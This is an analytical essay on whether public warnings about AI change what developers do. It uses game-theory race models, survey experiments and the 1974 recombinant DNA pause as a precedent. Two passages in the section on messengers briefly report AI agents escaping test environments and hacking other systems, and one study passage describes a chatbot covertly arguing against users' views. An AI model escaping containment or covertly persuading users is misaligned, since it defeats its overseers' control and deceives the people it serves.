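# Can public warnings alone change the course of AI? Ethical warnings compared with laws, courts and other levers

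## What a warning must change, and how to measure it

Researchers, ethicists, religious leaders and employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned for years that companies are developing AI dangerously. Some want a moratorium, which is a temporary halt. Others want pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it. Many ask for something narrower, such as a safety test before a product's release. They all use warnings, which are public statements that a technology is dangerous or wrong, made in the hope of changing what others do.

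Such statements attract notice, but it is much less clear whether they change what companies build and deploy, or whether companies change course only when somebody with power over them acts. A legislature can pass a law, a court can award damages, a funder can attach a condition to a grant, and a county can refuse a permit for a data center. A lever is any power of this kind that can make a developer act. Some levers work through binding rules, which an authority can enforce with a penalty. A voluntary commitment, by contrast, is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty.

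### Two meanings of "alone"

When people ask whether warnings alone can change the course of AI, they may mean one of two things.

The question may be whether awareness is enough without any lever. A developer would hear the warning, or learn that its customers and staff had heard it, and change what it does. The evidence would be a case where a developer changed its conduct and no law, lawsuit, permit or contract could have forced it to.

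Or they may be asking whether awareness leads people to use levers such as laws and courts. For example, legislators might pass a bill because voters are worried, or a prosecutor might open an investigation after reading the news. The law is then part of how the warning worked, rather than a competing explanation. The evidence has to show that the legislators or the prosecutor would not have acted without the warning.

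One event can support opposite answers about whether warnings work. Suppose parents complain for two years about an AI tutor, the school district bans it, and the vendor then withdraws it everywhere. Awareness alone was not enough, since the vendor ignored the parents until the ban, but it may well have prompted the ban.

Threats make it harder to separate the effects of warnings from those of laws and other levers. A company may promise restraint because it expects a law and wants to prevent it. The promise then depends on the possibility of a law, even though none has passed, and an observer who looks only for laws in force will wrongly attribute it to conscience.

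### The steps in between

Several steps separate a warning from a change in what a company does, and the warning can succeed at some of them but fail at a later one.

| Step | What has to happen | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People hear of the danger | Weekly counts of news stories or web searches |
| Belief | They come to think the danger is real | The same survey question before and after |
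| Salience | They give it weight against other issues | The share who name it, unprompted, among the issues that decide their vote |
| Demand for action | They ask somebody to do something | Letters to legislators, or votes on a ballot measure |
| Promise or law | A company commits itself, or a legislature binds it | The dated text, and whether it contains a penalty |
| Enforcement | An authority checks and punishes | Counts of inspections, fines and court orders |
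| Changed conduct | The developer builds, releases or withholds something different | Release dates, product features or test results |

Public awareness covers attention and belief but not salience, and awareness and salience can differ widely. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said that AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. This result measures belief, and a respondent who said "too quickly" could still vote entirely on the price of food.

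If warnings had an even chance of getting through each of the seven steps, fewer than one in a hundred would end in changed conduct. But real warnings can skip steps. An executive may read an essay and cancel a product that the public has never heard of, and a judge can rule against a company whether or not voters care. The order can also reverse, as when a court case alerts people to a danger after they missed every earlier warning about it.

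The early steps, attention and belief, are the easy ones to measure. A polling firm can test belief in a week, but checking whether a company trained a smaller model than it had planned requires records that the company usually keeps private. Researchers therefore collect more and more evidence about attention and belief, even though such evidence is the least useful for judging what developers do.

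### Why "it happened after the warning" proves little

Suppose a thousand scientists ask a company to delay a model, and three months later the company delays it. To judge whether the scientists caused the delay, we need some idea of what the company would have done if they had kept quiet. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so every claim about a warning's effect relies on some substitute for it.

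The order of events alone is poor evidence that a warning worked. If a company delays a product after a public letter, a frightening accident may have prompted both the letter and the delay. The engineers may also have been behind schedule anyway, in which case the executives could use the letter as a flattering explanation. Campaigners speak up when a legislature is already considering a bill, because they expect to be heard then, and the bill might have passed without them. People also retell the warnings that came before a great change and forget the many that were followed by no such change, which can make warnings seem more effective than they are.

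A rise in AI spending in the year after an open letter also does not show that the letter failed, because spending might have risen faster without it.

The cleanest of several better designs is the randomized experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read either a warning or a neutral text, then ask both groups the same questions or watch them do the same task. With enough people, the groups should differ only in what they read, so the neutral group shows roughly how the other group would have responded without the warning. But researchers can't randomly assign warnings to whole countries, or persuade the handful of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) to take part. These experiments mostly concern the early steps, and often only minutes pass between the reading and the questions.

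Critics often name some firms and leave out others, as researchers did when they audited facial recognition products, and the firms they leave out can serve as a comparison group. Imagine that the products of the named firms make errors in 30% of cases before a critical report and 10% a year later, while the unnamed firms go from 30% to 22%. The whole industry was improving, so 8 of the 20 points would presumably have come anyway. The remaining 12 are the estimate of what the report did. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

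effect = (change in targeted firms) − (change in untargeted firms)

This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had published anything. But critics tend to pick the worst performers, which have the most room to improve, and this makes the estimate too large. Unnamed firms also read the news and may quietly fix their products for fear of being named next, which would make the estimate too small.

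If every firm heard the warning, researchers can only compare the firms with their own earlier behavior. They fit a trend line to the period before the warning, extend it, and check whether later events depart from it. If a company had released a model every four months for three years, a nine-month gap would break the trend. But this method cannot separate the warning's effect from that of anything else that happened in the same month, such as a chip shortage or a change of chief executive. It also needs a long and fairly steady record, which is rare in AI.

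The last design, which political scientists call process tracing, uses minutes, emails, drafts and testimony to reconstruct who decided what, and why. If the company had drafted the new policy before the warning appeared, the warning did not cause it. The investigator also checks whether the people making the decision mentioned the warning in private, where they had nothing to gain by it. Process tracing gives no number, but few other methods can be used on a single historic decision. The main hazard is self-serving testimony. Companies like to credit their own conscience more than a pending lawsuit, and campaigners like to credit their campaign. A document from the time that its author never expected outsiders to read deserves more weight than either side's later account.

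### Two rival labs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is by a philosophy teacher, who reports that many students, once they grasp the argument that superintelligence could end humanity, first ask why anyone is still building it. (Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.) The question is fair, but a developer could believe the warning and carry on, even though it seems that believing it would make them stop. A small invented example shows how this could happen.

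Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 5, and there is a 2% chance of a disaster. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gains 9, the other gains 1, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If both race, each gains 4 and the chance is 20%. If there is a disaster, each lab loses 20 instead of gaining anything. So when both slow down, each lab can expect 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 20, or 4.5. This table shows what a lab can expect from its own choice in each case, calculated the same way.

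| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 4.5 | −1.1 |
| **Lab races** | 6.1 | −0.8 |

Racing is better in both columns. If the rival slows, racing yields 6.1 instead of 4.5; if the rival races, it yields −0.8 instead of −1.1. So both labs race and each expects to lose 0.8, although each could have had 4.5 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both labs know about the danger and care about it. The numbers are only illustrative, but people inside the companies are familiar with this kind of pressure. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) named competitive pressure as the reason no company slows down by itself, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

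For slowing to be the better choice whatever the rival does, a warning would have to persuade the labs that their loss from a disaster, L, is above 40, more than double the original 20. If the rival slows, slowing is worth 4.9 − 0.02L and racing is worth 8.1 − 0.1L, so slowing is better only when L is above 40. If the rival races, slowing is worth 0.9 − 0.1L and racing is worth 3.2 − 0.2L, so slowing is better when L is above 23. When L is between 23 and 40, each lab wants to do the opposite of the other, so one races, the other slows, and the chance of disaster settles at 10%.

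A warning could instead change how likely the labs think disaster is. If the loss stays at 20, the labs would have to raise their estimate of every probability of disaster by more than two-thirds. In both cases, the labs' own beliefs are what count. Public alarm affects this game only if it alters something the labs care about.

Warnings can also backfire. A warning that AI might soon overpower governments implies that AI is extremely powerful, and a lab may take mainly that from it. If the warning raises the lone racer's expected prize from 9 to 12, the loss needed to deter racing rises from 40 to about 74. A lab that expected its rival to slow would then still race, even if it now feared a loss of 50, two and a half times the original figure.

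A deeper objection to relying on fear comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that a catastrophe that would strike all rivals alike cancels out of each one's decision, so its size doesn't affect whether they wait. The two-lab arithmetic gives the same result if a lab thinks its own choice makes no difference to the danger. If its rival is racing and the lab puts the chance of disaster at 20% whatever it does, slowing is worth 0.8 − 0.2L and racing is worth 3.2 − 0.2L. Racing is ahead by 2.4 however large L is. The effect of a warning therefore depends heavily on whether a developer accepts that its own restraint would lower the risk. A lab that says "if we don't build it, someone else will" denies this, so a more vivid description of the disaster gives it no reason to slow down.

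A penalty can make both labs slow down without changing what anyone believes about the danger. With the original numbers, if an authority takes 2 from any lab that races, racing yields 4.1 if the rival slows and −2.8 if the rival races. Slowing yields 4.5 and −1.1, so both labs slow down. Any penalty above 1.6 would be enough, which is much smaller than the 20 that a warning has to add to the loss the labs fear.

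But the penalty must reach both rivals. If it falls on only one lab, that lab slows while the other keeps racing. The chance of disaster then drops from 20% to 10% instead of 2%, and the lab under the rule ends up with −1.1, worse off than when both were racing. A warning that convinces only one lab has the same result. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda find, in a formal model of competing firms, that one firm can hardly slow down by itself. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the race in their model becomes riskier as more firms join, and common rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

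### Rivals who can watch each other

The two labs choose once, at the same moment, and never meet again. Real developers adjust their speed month by month and can respond to one another, so restraint today can depend on what a rival did yesterday. Whether the prisoner's dilemma fits at all is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states choose between racing and pausing, and finds that self-interest could favor a moratorium. Much depends on how far apart the states are, because a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch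 up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models time explicitly. At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, roughly how much capability the world can handle, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and its likelihood stays the same or increases as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about those profits and not about harm to anyone else.

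Without any government, whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. When the danger is low, they race, and firms that start level cannot keep pacing together indefinitely. When it is high, pacing is stable and always racing is not. In between, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

Part of the condition is simple enough to write down. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Starting level at the safety threshold, both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together once the effective hazard of racing, a kind of average risk of disaster per unit of time, exceeds

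(1 − g)(α − β)

The cutoff is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing to the pace at which safety advances. If profits would grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoff is 5% a year. Yet in the middle range the firms can still get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid.

A warning has more ways to work here than in the one-shot example. It could raise the believed danger enough that racing is no longer the only stable outcome. In the middle range, it might not need to raise that belief further if it gave each firm reason to expect the other to hold back.

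*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American policy research organization RAND, models the same problem between states, with the United States and China competing for AGI. If the game is played once, each country sabotages the other, an outcome at least as bad as the two labs' race. When Root adds existential risks that accumulate as the competition goes on, conditions for cooperation can appear. If both governments recognize the growing danger, it partly serves the same purpose as the outside fine that made slowing the better choice for the two labs.

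Another model from RAND treats the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma and defines more specifically what recognition requires. In this model, the incentives favor acceleration until the rivals can base coordination on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows of them, knows that the other knows, and so on. This may be the best theoretical argument for warning in public, because a private briefing can inform both sides but leave each unsure what the other has been told. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

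Even when a danger is common knowledge, each side may still doubt that its rival will hold back. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds the condition that each must be sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. A rival may also need something in return for holding back. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

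Secrecy weakens all of these arrangements. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes breaking away from joint pacing more tempting. A law requiring companies to disclose what they have built internally could therefore help them slow down together, even if it did not limit what they may build.

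## Experiments on readers and software engineers

The labs in these models act on what they believe about the danger and about each other. Researchers can test directly whether a warning changes beliefs, at least in people who agree to take part, who are mostly ordinary readers and some software engineers.

### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think that warnings about AI catastrophe do harm by drawing attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation (the distraction hypothesis). *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie make a similar complaint in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, as does Albergotti (2026) in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*. Kayser-Bril (2026) is harsher, arguing in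 *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks, as cigarette companies once did by asking for more research.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment,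 people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

Reading five catastrophe headlines in a row raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe only modestly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence that catastrophe warnings distract from present harms is a single result from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment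 found no such drop. Each person took part only once, so the experiments can't show how long the shifts lasted.

This is good evidence that one worry does not push out another in the same reader's mind. Institutions may be different, because a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between superintelligence and biased hiring software, while a person can fear both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Kayser-Bril's charge concerns companies and regulators, so an experiment on newspaper readers barely tests it.

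### From worry to support for regulation

Messages about AI's dangers can also raise demand for government action, at least briefly. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician promised growth and new jobs. A balanced version combined the two.

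Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, so some of the increase may come from thinking about the subject.

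About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups, either in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. The follow-up was only about a quarter the size of the original survey, so it could have missed a lingering effect of a point or two. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US presidency and the German government fell. These events competed for people's attention, as other news would with a real warning.

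A large change in belief can produce only a small change in policy views. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans. One group read a short text stressing the electricity that AI consumes, another read one stressing the energy it could save, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about consumption lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, from a control-group average of 42.

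Job losses may be a better subject for a campaign than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The rankings don't measure whether any message works, so the extinction messages may still persuade people despite coming last. The catastrophe headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did change beliefs, however they might have ranked against other themes.

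### Who gives the warning, and what they can point to

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, attributing the same text to a scientist for some readers and to a journalist for others. Of the many outcomes measured, this affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

The heads of AI companies are more divisive messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it. Many were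 horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as far-fetched.

Incidents may well persuade people when executives do not, but this comparison cannot establish that, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and changed other lines at the same time. For example, the August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber. Participants in the July groups supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction in order to win support for testing AI systems.

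A live event gives a speaker more time to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a Harvard event in March 2026, before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments from Kestin. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

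These people had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Even so, 61% did not change their estimate.

An alarming message that persuades people may also frighten them. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) discusses the public call for slower progress that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in September 2026. The title's claim is plausible. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative text about energy also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. But that result reflects people's opinion of AI rather than their anxiety, and the text did not come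 from a company admitting fault.

The events Gardels recounts can't settle the matter either. Amodei spoke soon after a breakout by 1,200 OpenAI agents and a public warning from a former Anthropic researcher, and either could have alarmed people on its own. In a fair test, everyone would learn about the same incident, then some would see an admission of danger and others a denial or nothing. A denial might well frighten people more. Reactions in the July focus groups also suggest that an executive's admission would worry some audiences much more than others.

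### Cautionary news

News coverage is easier to measure than belief, but the two are not the same. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The rest, which came from the same search but were mainly about other topics, served as a comparison. The researchers used two language models to identify the implied moral of each article, such as a lesson about risk or progress.

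The share of AI articles with a cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions. But North American news was more negative in general, and when the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because an article can be negative because it warns about AI. Comparing AI articles with articles on other subjects avoids that problem and leads to a similar conclusion. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, against 41% of North American articles on other subjects. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of articles on AI were negative. The negative tone of American and Canadian coverage of AI therefore seems to reflect how newspapers there write in general more than any special alarm about AI.

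Even a real surge in cautionary stories would not show that readers had changed their minds. Editors may print warnings because their readers are already worried, and many people skip or soon forget such stories. Trippenbach and colleagues report that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent coverage of AI risk. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

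### Engineers and codes of ethics

Engineers can act on a warning by refusing a task or building something differently. Professional bodies have long tried to influence them through codes of ethics, including one from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem, and said what they would do. Telling some of them to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers.

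With 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it rules out the possibility that reading a code of ethics greatly changes how engineers decide. Murphy-Hill, quoted by NC State (2018), still thought it admirable to keep the code up to date, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behavior.

In the same data, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to Never Work in Theory (2022), which reviews research on software development. This is only a hint, because the sample was very small and people who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with. Still, the pattern resembles that in the focus groups, where a specific incident had more effect than a general warning.

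AI researchers may be harder than the public to persuade with a warning to stop. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public in May 2024 about AI that might have feelings or perceptions of its own. Among the researchers, 68% agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now, but 66% opposed an outright government ban on such AI.

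41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17% of the researchers. The survey measured opinions that people already held and did not test how either group responds to a warning.

### Votes, purchases and company decisions

Battiston and colleagues went further than most by giving participants a chance to act. They put three petitions on Change.org, calling for policies in line with the three statements. Almost 43% of participants said they were willing to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Part of the drop may be because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. The pessimistic statement, which had done most to raise demand for intervention, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read. Winning a vote is harder than winning a signature, because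 voters must also consider the issue important enough to affect their choice.

Americans who read Brodeur and colleagues' negative text said they would use AI less. Yet the text did not significantly change their preference for AI-enabled over ordinary thermostats, fridges or washing machines, or their willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription. Nobody in the experiment bought or canceled anything. Newer research still relies mostly on questionnaires. The registered plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial scheduled for June 2026, lists six indexes of beliefs and policy views among its main outcomes but only one behavior, whether people opt in to training.

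Survey participants also pay far more attention than ordinary readers. Battiston and colleagues' survey required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment under more natural conditions. For eight weeks, some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The chatbot had little effect on their views, partly because few people ever raise any given political topic with a chatbot. The study concerns persuasion by chatbots rather than warnings about them, but newspaper readers can ignore a warning just as easily.

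Experiments could also underestimate the effect of public warnings. An experiment delivers one message once to a person who reads it alone, whereas a public warning can go on for years and reaches voters, legislators and rival companies together, so it may create common knowledge among rivals. A survey that warns people privately cannot do this.

Company decisions are the furthest from what these experiments measured. The developers who read the 11 scenarios answered for themselves, without a manager who could overrule them or a competitor about to release first. An executive deciding whether to train a larger model must consider investors and rivals.

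## Biologists who paused their own research

People who want AI companies to hold back often point to 1974, when a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and the colleagues apparently did. This episode is probably the strongest precedent for the view that a warning can change what experts do, because the people who heard it put off work they wanted to do.

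### The halt of 1974

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen worked out how to do this in the early 1970s. They could then put the joined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous new gene might spread beyond the laboratory.

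Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had dropped a plan to put DNA from a tumor virus into bacteria. Then other laboratories began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into bacteria. Some wanted to do the experiment Berg had given up, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. In April 1974 Berg met a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they decided to ask for a halt.

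In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They urged only careful thought about work with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

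Boyer and Cohen, who invented the technique, were among the eleven signers. They asked for limits on it and promised to observe those limits themselves.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", although many scientists protested. *Another Asilomar?*, in The Scientist, calls it only "widely accepted". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so "universally observed" can only mean that no violation became known.

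There is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the letter. Berg and colleagues wrote that several groups were already planning to make recombinant DNA from viruses and other sources, and the requests for plasmids show that some scientists meant to do the experiments the letter asked them to put off. As far as anyone knows, they held off for about seven months.

The biologists gave up fairly little by waiting, though. They could work on other experiments in the meantime, and they knew from the planned meeting roughly when the halt would end. Since the whole field stopped together, nobody lost a discovery to a rival who carried on.

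### From a conference to funding conditions

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how to resume the paused research. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed containment suited to its apparent risk. Physical containment meant barriers such as sealed cabinets, while biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists also agreed to postpone some experiments, including those that copied DNA from the most dangerous germs.

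Conscience may have had some help. Lawyers attended too, and told the scientists that a laboratory worker who fell ill might sue.

The agreement appeared in the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), which was not binding. But NIH had helped pay for the report, as the Academy acknowledged in it, and could attach conditions to its grants. It did so in June 1976 by issuing guidelines modeled on the conference, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH funding.

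In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified under its guidelines. The researchers destroyed the material and started again with an approved plasmid. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would.

The warning is easy to connect to the rules that followed, because the biologists' letter of July 1974 included a request for an NIH committee. NIH had set one up by October, and the committee turned the Asilomar principles into rules. Without the letter, NIH might have acted eventually, perhaps after an accident, but it is hard to see why it would have acted in 1974.

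### The dispute in Cambridge

Some people who lived near the laboratories were dissatisfied with the guidelines. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at the second-highest level of containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was receptive. In July the city council imposed its own moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels and appointed a board of residents to study the question.

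The board heard months of testimony from both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February the council wrote these recommendations into a city ordinance. The council's moratorium had lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the biologists' moratorium.

The research resumed in both cases, but the pause in Cambridge applied to Harvard's researchers whether or not they agreed with it. The ordinance also covered everyone in the city, including any company without NIH funding. Scientists had again given the warning, this time against the wishes of many colleagues, and without them the council might never have looked at Harvard's building plans.

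### Did Asilomar keep regulators out?

Critics think the scientists at Asilomar were partly protecting their own authority. The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it funded the research it was regulating. When Congress considered bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed.

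The timing counts against the harshest version of this charge. Congress had no such bill before it in July 1974, and the letter did much to attract its attention. Scientists who mainly wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to have announced in *Science* that their work might spread cancer. They also asked for rules from NIH, which could cut off their funding. Defenders add that NIH could adjust its rules as evidence came in, and it began relaxing them at the end of 1978 because experiments had not borne out the worst fears. Congress would probably have found it harder to rewrite a statute.

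This is a good defense of the letter but a weaker defense of the lobbying three years later. By then biologists had an arrangement that suited them, and they cited its success to argue against a law. Companies can use a voluntary commitment the same way, with less justification if nobody can cut off their funding for breaking it.

### Mirror bacteria

Fifty years after the Berg letter, another group of biologists tried to stop research into creating mirror bacteria before it produced anything dangerous. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

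In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could probably feed themselves in the wild.

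The 38 authors recommended against permitting any research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders to declare that they would not support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, which would bring scientists close to making a living mirror cell. But they wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs.

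Like Berg's committee, this group included people whose own research was at stake. Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, meeting in February 2019, picked mirror bacteria as a compelling idea for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that holders of a 2019 NSF grant to build mirror cells later signed the warning.

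These scientists changed their minds before the public warning, however, and a funder helped start the process. According to Ornes, someone at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the organization began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study this and other biological dangers. Most of the eventual authors were skeptical at first and became worried as they worked through the biology. Much of the persuasion therefore happened in discussions among a few dozen specialists, and the article in *Science* then made their conclusion public.

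By July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. These refusals are the closest thing to a lever so far. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes going further, with coordinated limits on funding and checks on customers who buy critical materials.

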